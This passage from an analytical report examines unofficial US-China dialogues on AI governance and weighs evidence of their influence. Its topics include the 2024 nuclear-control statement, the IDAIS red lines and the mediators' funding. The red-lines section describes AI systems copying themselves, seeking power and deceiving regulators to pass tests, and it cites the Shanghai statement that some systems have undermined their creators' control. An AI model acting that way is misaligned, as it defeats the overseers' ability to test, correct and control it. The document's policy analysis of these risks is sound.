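Edelman also argued that unofficial participants can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". Officials have no time for a 100-hour dialogue or a 50-page study of every question. Outsiders can do that work, and a government can use the parts it likes and ignore the rest. He said that track two may produce better ideas than official talks, but did not claim that it has better access.

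The argument is a convincing case for holding the talks, but it also implies that their influence is hard to prove. If a government can use an idea and deny where it came from, outsiders often cannot tell a successful dialogue from one that officials ignored.

Mutual interest has also not protected the talks from politics. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, by Xiao and Zhu, two of the Chinese participants, describes progress between 2019 and 2024 as halting. Hass told Edelman that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and others achieved a lot. At the webinar, Xiao said that new American sanctions had made it harder to meet. In September 2026, she wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that researchers needed to be able to take part without fearing for their future travel.

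### Doubts about access and independence

The most prominent Americans in the dialogue served Democratic presidents. This was useful in 2024, when Kahl and Hass could expect former colleagues in the Biden administration to take their calls. It is probably less useful under Trump, especially now that Bessent and the trade negotiators handle AI talks with China. The dialogue began during Trump's first term and has continued into his second, so both Trump administrations have at least tolerated it, but that does not mean anyone in the White House reads the results.

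The Chinese team is close to the state. Fu Ying spent her career in the foreign ministry, and CISS works with military and government researchers at home. In May 2026 it invited experts from the military's National Defense University and a government telecommunications academy to discuss cooperation with the United States on AI risks, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2026). Like the Western scientists at Pugwash, the American participants therefore cannot always tell a colleague's opinion from the official line. These connections also give the Chinese members a better chance of reaching officials than most independent academics would have.

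Even at Brookings, some people think unofficial talks need more support from government leaders. Kyle Chan, a fellow there, said in October 2026 that an official dialogue matters because it shows that Beijing has approved the subject, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by the recent graduate Yaqi Li, argues that the dialogue has limited reach in Washington. Li supports the talks but argues that their participants move in different professional circles from the people who brief Congress on AI. The glossary also has no established route to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the US government. Li proposes setting up official contacts between the dialogue and standards bodies in both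 countries, recruiting more participants into government, and briefing policymakers regularly.

Briefings would be the easiest of these to arrange. The complaint about NIST is less persuasive. Li says the glossary defines "frontier model" more precisely than either government does, but the American glossary has no entry for that term. Many of its definitions come from Pentagon documents and a few from NIST itself, so NIST would learn little from them. The Chinese definitions would be more useful to American officials, particularly those preparing for the official dialogue.

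Members of both delegations, including Sisson, have also published essays together, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* and Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. Officials can read these without attending the dialogue, but publication is not evidence that they have. The dialogue's supporters usually cite the nuclear statement as evidence that it changed something.

### Who claims credit for the nuclear statement

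Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told NPR in September 2026 that the Lima statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at the track-two level, but he did not name the dialogue. In May 2024 he had told DefenseScoop (2024) about a closed track-two meeting in Thailand. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met in Munich that February and in Bali that June, so the Thai meeting was part of another series. If Shanahan is right, several conveners may deserve credit for the statement.

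Kahl was more careful. He told the Brookings webinar that the dialogue had found agreement on human control of nuclear launches, and that he was proud that the presidents had "endorsed this principle". He implied a connection between the two but did not assert one. Forrest went further and said that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is very unlikely, because Brookings published the American glossary in August 2024, and Hass and Kahl had already reported the agreement on nuclear weapons in April.

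All three men have reasons to think well of unofficial talks, since Shanahan and Kahl have spent years on them and Forrest has funded them. None of the three was in office when American officials prepared the Lima statement so, unlike Beran, they were not describing what their own government had done.

### The dates and the texts

Hass and Kahl's article of 5 April 2024, published by Brookings, is the earliest clear public record of the dialogue's agreement on nuclear weapons. They wrote that both teams believed humans, not AI, must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The interim report that Tsinghua CISS published the next day lists several areas of consensus but does not mention nuclear weapons. The Chinese team may have thought the subject too sensitive to publicise, or considered the agreement less firm than the Americans did.

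The US government had adopted the principle before then. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy at the time. He left office the following summer and then led the American team in the dialogue, so he is more likely to have brought the principle from the Pentagon than to have picked it up in the talks.

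Before the Woodside summit in November 2023, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, said the White House was interested in talking to China about limiting AI's role in nuclear command, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). The article also cited a South China Morning Post report that Biden and Xi were about to promise a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. At the summit, the two leaders agreed only to hold talks on AI.

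Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, and accounts of them conflict. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) reports that they were not believed to have covered nuclear decisions. MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) describes a meeting about military uses of AI that drifted into politics and trade. Their earlier article, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), says the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue helped lay the groundwork for Geneva but gives no details.

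The dialogue's last round before the presidents met in Lima took place in Venice on 7 October 2024, nearly six weeks earlier. The published agenda covered the risks of advanced AI, disinformation and future plans, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 11th Round of the U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nuclear weapons were not a listed topic, though they may have come up in the session on advanced AI or over dinner.

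On 16 November, Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two governments had never said this before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had not publicly stated the principle before.

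The White House credited the official dialogue on AI and the two countries' support for each other's resolutions at the United Nations. It did not mention unofficial talks, but this is only weak evidence that they played no part, since a government that values deniability would not disclose where it had tested an idea. The wording resembles Hass and Kahl's sentence, but any short statement of the principle would, so the resemblance does not show whether the talks had an influence.

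### Other explanations

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government had decided to keep humans in control for its own reasons, and that the two sides negotiated only when and where to say so. This is plausible because no leader has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. An expert told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". China had also told the United Nations in 2022 that acceptable autonomous weapons should always remain under human control, a principle that is easy to extend to nuclear weapons.

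If the statement conceded so little, though, it is odd that it took another year after Woodside. Chinese leaders, who had long been wary of official nuclear talks, may have wanted to be sure that one sentence about AI would not lead to demands for information about their arsenal. Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue could have told them that the Americans were asking for very little.

That would be a real contribution, and it fits what is known about the people and the dates. But Shanahan gave no such account, and official bargaining could have provided the same reassurance. Xi may also have wanted a modest success at his last meeting with Biden. The best-supported explanation is that the principle came from American policy and officials negotiated the statement. Unofficial talks may have made China somewhat more willing to agree, but that is a much weaker claim than "only possible".

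### What evidence of transfer would look like

Researchers who want to know whether unofficial talks changed a policy usually try to trace an idea from one person to the next, a method political scientists call process tracing. Evangelista and Rani did this for missile defence. They asked who made the argument at a meeting, who changed their mind, whom that person advised, and whether the government then acted on the advice.

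The first steps in the chain are often fairly easy to document, and the last is usually the hardest. For the Lima statement, even the middle steps are undocumented. Chinese members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue accepted the principle, at least according to the American members, and some had connections to the Chinese state. But nobody has publicly identified which of them spoke to which official, or what that official believed beforehand.

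The dialogue reached agreement before Lima, and Shanahan's claim would be doubtful if it had not. But the timing would be the same if diplomats had produced the official statement on their own, so it is weak evidence for the claim. A memo from a CISS scholar to the foreign ministry in the summer of 2024, recommending the statement and explaining why the Americans would accept it, would be much stronger evidence. So would an American negotiator's recollection of using an unofficial meeting to find out whether China would agree.

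Such evidence may take decades to appear, as it did for Pugwash. Readers would need to treat a memo from CISS as cautiously as Millionshchikov's report on Pugwash, since the memo's author might want to justify the dialogue.

A fair assessment of the dialogue would also count the proposals that governments did not adopt. In April 2024 Hass and Kahl listed three points on which the teams agreed about the use of AI weapons: humans should control nuclear weapons, AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, and those weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight. In Lima, Biden and Xi announced only the nuclear point. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 comes close to the point about human oversight, but he did not say where the idea had come from. Agreement in the dialogue was not enough to produce an official commitment on all three points within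 a few months.

In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of CISS suggests dividing the operation of nuclear weapons into steps and looking for the risks of AI at each one. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president could order a real attack, and a human would still have made the decision. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, so the two governments would have to agree on which uses are too dangerous. Because this proposal is unusual, it is easier to trace than an obvious one would be.

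The dialogue took up AI and nuclear weapons again in Dubai in November 2025, building on what the presidents had agreed, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Here the governments were influencing the dialogue. If officials later adopt a step-by-step review like Sun's, the dialogue's influence on them will be easier to trace, because few people would arrive at the same detailed plan independently. The conveners could make it easier still by keeping dated copies of their proposals, recording which officials received them, and publishing the file once it is no longer sensitive.

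## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and the West, run by the Safe AI Forum, a small American nonprofit. Each of its five meetings since October 2023 has produced a signed public statement, whereas the Brookings and Tsinghua teams published nothing for their first few years. Five months after the first meeting, participants presented proposals to senior Chinese officials in Beijing. The scientists' fame gave them this access, but there is little evidence that officials adopted the proposals.

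### How the Safe AI Forum began

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Four well-known scientists convened it in name. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Stuart Russell founded an AI safety centre at Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua, is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, did the practical work of organising and facilitating the meeting, according to its *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

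Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had worked on the meeting with FAR.AI, then founded the Safe AI Forum. Heide was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and co-wrote, with two others, the 2023 paper that compared AI dialogues with Pugwash. The Forum started as a "fiscally sponsored" project, meaning an established charity, in this case FAR.AI, took legal responsibility for it until it had its own charitable status. This let the founders arrange meetings of eminent people before they had a full organisation.

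In *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, FAR.AI dates its separation from the Safe AI Forum to the second half of 2024. It announced that the separation was complete in May 2025, in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The two organisations are still close, and Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, joined the Forum's board in a personal capacity.

According to IDAIS, the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, which removes one conflict of interest but does not show who funds it. The Berggruen Institute, which also helps to fund the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, hosted the 2024 meeting in Venice. China Focus lists Berggruen, Minderoo and Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety work, among the main donors to unofficial US-China research on AI, but does not specify which of them support the Forum.

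The Forum has changed Chinese partners from meeting to meeting, while Brookings has worked with the same one throughout. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence co-hosted the 2024 meeting in Beijing, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the 2025 meeting in Shanghai. The Forum probably found these partners through its guests. Yao is dean of the Qi Zhi Institute, and the Beijing Academy's founding chairman had signed the first statement.

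### The first statement

Nineteen people signed the statement at Ditchley, including Heide, Gleave and a doctoral student. They asked governments to register all models above a certain capability level, monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of frontier developers. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The full text is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

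The most drastic proposal was for "red lines". If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to immediately shut down the system and every copy of it. The signatories did not say what the lines were. There is also no obvious way to shut down every copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

### The Beijing red lines

The scientists defined the lines at their second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024. About two dozen people signed, among them Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed too. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five lines:

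- **Copying or improving itself.** No AI system should be able to do either without a human's explicit approval and help. This includes building a new system as capable as itself or more so.
- **Seeking power.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Helping to make weapons.** No system should make people substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
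- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able, acting by itself, to carry out attacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

Deception is on the list because regulators rely on tests to find out whether a model has crossed the other lines, and a model that could hide its abilities could cross one and still pass.

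The red lines are clear enough to debate but too vague to enforce. Suppose a model writes most of the code for its successor, while engineers read summaries and click "approve". The engineers have given explicit approval, but it is debatable whether they have assisted. "Unduly" and "substantially" are just as open to interpretation. The signatories knew that the lines needed better definitions, and asked researchers to develop tests for them before any system came close to crossing one.

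They also proposed that countries lose access to global markets if their AI rules failed an international audit. This penalty would give the lines some force, but the United States and China would both have to let outsiders judge their laws.

### From red lines to duties in Venice and Shanghai

Each of the Beijing red lines is worded as a rule for AI systems, although only people can be held to a rule. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the statement, seems to have noticed this problem. Zeng's *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* adds "human redlines" to those for AI, including a rule against giving up meaningful human control.

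At the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists set out what regulators and developers would have to do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) describes a system in which the duties grow with a model's capabilities. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability that suggest a model may be close to a red line. A developer whose model stayed below them would need to do only limited testing.

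Above a threshold, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would get access to the developer's staff, systems and records, and governments could require experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. After release, the developer would keep monitoring the model and build in automatic checks that shut it down if it ran in conditions the safety case did not cover.

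The signatories proposed that each government set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would agree on model registration, incident reporting, "tripwires" and contingency plans through a new international body. The signatories also wanted funds for research on verification, so that one country could check another's safety claims without seeing its secrets.

This document is much more useful to an official than the Beijing list, but it depends on science that did not yet exist. The signatories wrote that nobody yet knew how to control very advanced AI. A government that strictly demanded a convincing safety case would therefore have to stop the most capable models until that science existed.

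The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with deception. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists more than 30 signatories to the meeting's statement. They wrote that some existing AI systems had shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked governments to require safety evaluations, attempts to make models misbehave, and monitoring before and after release. They again called for global red lines, this time with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also called for research on systems that are safe by design, rather than made safe by safeguards added later.

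### London, April 2026

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists all four founding scientists as signatories.

They turned from the risk of AI escaping control to the risk of people misusing it. They predicted that within a year, non-state actors with very few resources would have some of the cyberattack abilities that only states had previously possessed. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to write these into a "legal compact" because they thought voluntary promises were not enough. Trusted defenders would get early access so they could fix security holes first. To reduce biological risk, developers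 of open-weight models would filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and companies that make DNA to order would have to screen their customers' orders.

In the London text, the scientists wrote that some frontier systems could now carry out offensive cyber operations that had once taken specialists weeks, and that AI was outperforming experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. In Shanghai they had already described systems that undermined human control. So by the signatories' own account, the five red lines set in Beijing had not stopped developers from coming close to at least three of them within about two years, and perhaps crossing some.

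A signed text can mean different things to its signatories. Tsinghua University's *Preventing large-scale harm to society from AI-driven attacks* (2026) prints the English original with the official Chinese translation. In the English version, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while in the Chinese it is hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. That looks like a translation error, but a difference in how the two versions define non-state actors could matter in practice. The English definition covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to, whereas the Chinese covers actors without a government's authorisation. A private hacking company working under a government contract, the kind of group that the two governments accuse each other of using, would seem to count as a non-state actor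 only under the English definition.

### How the scientists write a statement

The meetings follow a similar plan. In Beijing the scientists spent the first day presenting research and discussing possible regulation, agreed on a text, and took it to officials and company chiefs the next day. In Venice they began with sessions on early-warning thresholds, government safety institutes, verification and international governance. They wrote their statement in the first half of the event, then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*.

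Somebody probably brings a draft to the dialogues, because a few dozen people can hardly write several pages of policy in a day or two. That person has a lot of influence, since participants argue about the proposals in front of them. The Forum's staff are the most likely drafters. Four of them also signed the Venice statement, so the Forum is a party to the consensus as well as the host of the dialogues.

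Two versions of the Venice statement differ on how much money should go to the new research funds. Gardels printed the recommendations just after the meeting in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in Noema, the Berggruen Institute's magazine. In that version, the funds should eventually reach a third of spending on AI research and development, the share the scientists had asked for in both earlier statements. The archived version has only "a significant fraction". If Noema printed the earlier text, as it probably did, the signatories gave up a checkable target for vaguer wording that more people could accept.

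### What famous signatories add

Hinton and Bengio did much of the neural network research behind modern AI, so critics cannot easily dismiss their warnings as uninformed. Their names also attract attention. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, which covered the Beijing meeting, mentioned that people sometimes call the two men the "godfathers of AI". Because Yao and Zhang sign alongside them, neither government can easily treat a statement as the other's propaganda.

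This prestige helped the Forum gain access to officials, as former officials do for the National Committee and Brookings. Although the Forum was new and had no government behind it, it could offer Chinese officials a meeting with people whose work they had probably heard of. The officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). That is the organisers' description, and an official risks little by expressing enthusiasm to a Turing Award winner. Still, the Forum's guests met senior officials again after the Shanghai meeting, so the first session had at least not put the Chinese side off.

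The dialogues' access to the two governments is lopsided. The organisers reported no session with American officials at the first four meetings, though unnamed policymakers attended the one in Venice. None of the five meetings took place in the United States.

A Turing Award also does not make its winner an expert in trade law or diplomacy. Bengio's opinion on whether a model could deceive its testers deserves great weight, but the award does not qualify him to judge whether Congress would accept an international audit of American AI rules. The signatures also do not commit the signatories' employers. A senior executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed the statement in Venice, but this did not mean that Singapore had adopted it.

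### Whether governments used the statements

Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped found the series, made the strongest claim for it in the announcement of the Venice meeting. He said that many governments, "including China", had used the series' statements as a source in making policies and regulations. He did not name any, but the statements are public and dated, so outsiders can look for their wording in official documents.

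China supported human control of autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2022, a year before the scientists first met. "Human control" is the most suggestive match between the dialogues and later official statements, but it may therefore not reflect the scientists' influence. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), which the Chinese government hosts in Shanghai, urges countries to ensure that "AI always remains under human control". Xi used similar words in Washington that September.

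Comparing statements on shutdown procedures gives the same result. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official remarks compiled by MIRI, an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, includes a call by China's ambassador for humans to be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". The ambassador made the remark at the UN Security Council in July 2023, three months before the scientists made a similar proposal at Ditchley, so if anyone borrowed the idea, it was more likely the scientists.

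China published an official declaration on AI governance in July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, when officials would still have remembered the red lines. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) opens with a call for "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness", but this wording is too general to trace to any particular source.

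Two later matches are closer. The 2026 conference statement warns that frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure, a central concern of the London text three months earlier. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 resembles the incident reporting that the scientists had asked for in Venice two years before.

Neither is strong evidence of transfer. Officials could see that AI was getting better at hacking, and several other groups had proposed an incident channel. The scientists had also wanted something much bigger, an international body with registration and tripwires. These official passages include none of their more unusual ideas, such as a ban on self-copying, a third of research budgets for safety, or market access that depends on an audit. A Chinese rule that included any of these would be much better evidence.

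Participants could still have influenced their governments without leaving a trace in the wording. China Focus argues that the series draws its authority from participants who also advise their governments. Two of the Shanghai signatories work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which has direct government ties, and could have passed on what they heard. That makes Zhang's claim plausible, but no official has confirmed it. The statements may mainly have given Chinese officials respectable support for things they already wanted to say.

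### Do the guests already agree?

A critic might object that the Forum's statements reflect its choice of participants, since it invites people who worry about extreme risks. This objection has some merit, especially on the Chinese side. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that warnings of an AI doomsday feel remote and Western to many people in China, partly because they expect the state to shut down a dangerous system. An American reader who took the signatories as typical of Chinese opinion would be badly misled. The lists of signatories also leave out anyone who attended and refused to sign.

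People who share a fear of AI can still disagree about what to do, and it took work to move from "AI may be dangerous" to thresholds, audits and safety cases. The participants also became more varied. At Ditchley they were mostly academics, while later signatories included executives of Chinese AI companies and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. A useful test for future meetings would be whether a well-known sceptic signs their statements.

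### Who can carry out the proposals

The signatories control neither government and few of them run companies, so their agreement has little binding force, as events in September 2026 showed. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the development of frontier AI in cooperation with China, the Chinese foreign ministry called the proposal "fearmongering". Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). An industry analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) thought China would never accept a pause shaped by American companies.

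Gardels sees the scientists' distance from power as their strength. He argues that companies and security officials have too much momentum behind them, and that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside have the moral weight to resist that momentum. This describes Hinton better than the chief executive of Zhipu, who has a commercial interest in AI. At every meeting, the Forum has to choose between disinterested scientists and executives. Executives can change what their companies build, but each one who signs makes the group look less disinterested. So far, most of the executives who have signed are Chinese, and no head of a leading American AI company has signed.

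### Donors and the choice of subject

People who distrust AI safety donors, including some American politicians, may suspect them of using their money to control what the scientists discuss. There is no evidence that a donor has dictated any of the statements, but a donor who cares about extreme risks has no need to dictate to an organisation whose declared mission is to reduce them. The Forum had chosen its subject before the participants arrived, just as the NRDC had already taken a side on nuclear testing. The Berggruen Institute provided the building for the Venice meeting, and its president signed the statement.

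The Chinese co-hosts offer some protection against donor influence, since they have their own reasons for choosing topics and do not depend on American donors' approval. But their closeness to the state raises a different suspicion, and the Forum cannot dispel either suspicion by citing the other. Publishing its donors' names and the amounts they gave with each statement would help ease the suspicion about donor influence.

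### Public statements and candour

Having to publish a consensus makes participants less candid, as Samm Sacks observed, and the effect is visible in what the scientists leave out. The Beijing statement does not mention export controls or how either military uses AI, two of the most divisive subjects between the governments. In London the scientists warned about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals, but not about China or the United States, which have some of the strongest hacking abilities in the world. A Chinese or American signatory would probably not agree to a sentence about their own government's hackers. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams can discuss these subjects because they do not have to publish a joint text afterwards.

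In return, outsiders can compare the Forum's statements with later policy, and nobody can accuse it of hiding its conclusions, as the Senate staff accused Pugwash. Outsiders mostly can't make that comparison for the private dialogues, so the evidence for the Forum's influence may look weaker partly because the Forum's record is much easier to check.

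## Private mediators and talks with AI companies: the Shaikh Group and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue

Some conveners do no AI research, don't campaign on AI policy and publish very little. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly on Middle East conflicts, brought staff from three North American AI companies to Geneva in July and October 2023 to meet Chinese experts. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a nonprofit mediator based in Geneva, has held unofficial talks on military AI with Chinese and American participants. Both organisations are used to working in secret, which retired officers and diplomats usually welcome, but secret meetings between competing companies can create legal problems.

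### The Geneva meetings of 2023

The Financial Times made the meetings public in January 2024, citing several people with direct knowledge of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had sent scientists and policy experts. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind knew about the talks but did not join, and that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. The headline of Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* is therefore misleading, because it implies that Chinese companies attended.

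Most of the detail comes from unnamed sources. The three companies and Tsinghua declined to comment. The Chinese embassy in the UK made a general statement that China supported efforts to discuss AI governance.

One unnamed negotiator said that White House, British and Chinese officials knew about the meetings beforehand. Firstpost says the governments gave their "support", but Il Sole 24 Ore and Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* say only that they were aware of the talks. It is safer to say that the governments were aware, though people from Chinese state institutions would probably not have gone to Geneva twice against their government's wishes.

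The participants discussed misinformation, threats to social cohesion and the need for more investment in safety research. They also discussed policy proposals linked to the UN Security Council's meeting on AI in July 2023 and the British AI summit that November. Firstpost says the talks contributed to both events. Asia Business Daily says the participants discussed proposals from both in more detail. That cannot be right for the summit, which took place after the second Geneva meeting, though the participants may have been preparing for it.

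One participant overstated what the group could do when they told the Financial Times that there was "no way" to set international standards for AI safety without agreement among this group. The companies' representatives could change how their own firms built models, but a Tsinghua professor could not make commitments on behalf of ByteDance.

The participants planned further talks on how to make AI systems follow laws and social norms, but no later round seems to have become public. The talks may have ended, or the organisers may have become better at keeping them secret.

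Chinese companies did join other dialogues. ByteDance's head of research signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing in March 2024, five months after the second Geneva meeting. In February 2025 the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), which is close to the foreign ministry, included people from the private sector in its delegation to another unofficial AI dialogue with Americans, according to CPIFA's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2025). Chinese companies may be more willing to attend when a Chinese institution that officials trust invites them, so a mediator from Cyprus would need such an institution as a partner.

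### The Shaikh Group's background

The Shaikh Group describes itself as an "independent organisation", founded in September 2015 and based in Cyprus. That description does not specify whether it is a company or a charity, so it may not be a nonprofit. A private company can charge for mediation and, unlike a nonprofit, pay its surplus to owners. It may also have to disclose much less than a nonprofit, which often has to publish accounts. Press coverage of the Geneva meetings does not identify who paid for them.

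The founder, Salman Shaikh, previously directed the Brookings Institution's centre in Doha, according to BPUR's profile *Salman Shaikh*. He had also worked for the United Nations on Lebanon and the Middle East peace process, and in the private office of Sheikha Moza, the wife of Qatar's former emir, according to Normandie pour la Paix, a French peace forum. These jobs would have given him contacts in several governments. A suspicious participant might ask whether Qatar paid for the AI talks. His jobs are not evidence that it did, and the group could answer most easily by naming its funders.

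### The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue and military AI

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) is much easier to examine. It is a Swiss nonprofit foundation, set up in 1999, that had 348 staff and 64 active projects in 2025, according to its annual report, *Mitigating War, Pursuing Peace* (2026). It has worked in China since 2008.

The main product of the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's (HD) AI work with American and Chinese participants is a draft code of conduct for military systems that use AI. Over two years, HD consulted academics and former officials from the United States, China, Europe and Latin America, with backgrounds in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design and law. HD wanted them to set aside their governments' public positions and see whether they could agree on limits before such systems became too common to restrict.

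The experts' agreement was modest. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, they thought that considering restrictions like those in the draft could make the systems safer and reduce the risk of escalation, a view they could all hold without accepting any particular restriction. There is no sign that either government has adopted the code.

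HD may deserve a little credit for the 2024 nuclear statement. DefenseScoop reported that when Jack Shanahan joined unofficial talks on military AI in about 2020, the participants were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct. That code could have been HD's draft or a separate one.

HD's recent work on AI has mostly involved other countries. In September 2025, military and foreign ministry officials from 12 states met in Geneva to discuss how AI systems that advise commanders could escalate a conflict. HD also held four dialogues between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025 with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which also runs the dialogue with Brookings. Technology companies took part in the China–Europe dialogues, according to CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

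In one scenario, an AI system mistook a civilian ship for a military one, and the countries involved had no standard way to contact each other about it. The experts recommended slowing AI-assisted decisions enough for people to exercise judgement, and sharing information about technical weaknesses and serious incidents. They also suggested inviting defence and foreign policy officials as observers, which would make the talks track 1.5.

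HD's US-China talks in 2025 covered collisions at sea, military rivalry, trade in rare earths and nuclear risks, and HD does not list AI among the subjects. On nuclear risks, it reports a "quiet shuttling of ideas" before the 2026 summits between Trump and Xi. Most research institutes carry messages in this way only occasionally. HD does not say what the ideas were or who received them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they had any effect.

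### Who pays for HD

HD had an income of 46.1 million Swiss francs in 2025. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland gave it general funding. The European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Canada, Australia and private donors also gave significant amounts. HD does not say which of them paid for its AI work, which was probably a small part of its spending. The China programme took 4 per cent of operating expenditure, and all work on digital conflict, which includes social media and cyberattacks as well as AI, took 8 per cent.

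Neither the United States nor China is among the named donors, which is useful for a mediator between them. However, most of the named governments are American allies, and the board includes a former American ambassador, Karl Eikenberry, but no former Chinese official. The imbalance is greater in the China-Europe dialogue, because many of HD's funders are on the European side. CISS is hardly independent either, since it does research for Chinese ministries. Each side therefore has some reason to doubt the other's convener, though the four dialogues went ahead.

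### What mediators add, and what they lack

A mediator does not need a view on nuclear testing or AI risk, whereas the NRDC wanted a test ban and the scientists who sign the red lines think advanced AI could be catastrophic. A Chinese general who thinks talk of AI catastrophe is exaggerated can therefore accept HD's invitation without seeming to have changed his mind. But mediators have an interest in keeping talks going, because their donors pay for talks, so they may be slow to admit that a dialogue is achieving nothing.

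Mediators also have more practice at keeping secrets than most universities. HD regularly talks to armed groups and warring governments, and could not do so if it repeated what they said. The work can be dangerous. Russian authorities arrested Laurent Vinatier, an HD employee, in Moscow in 2024 and held him until early 2026.

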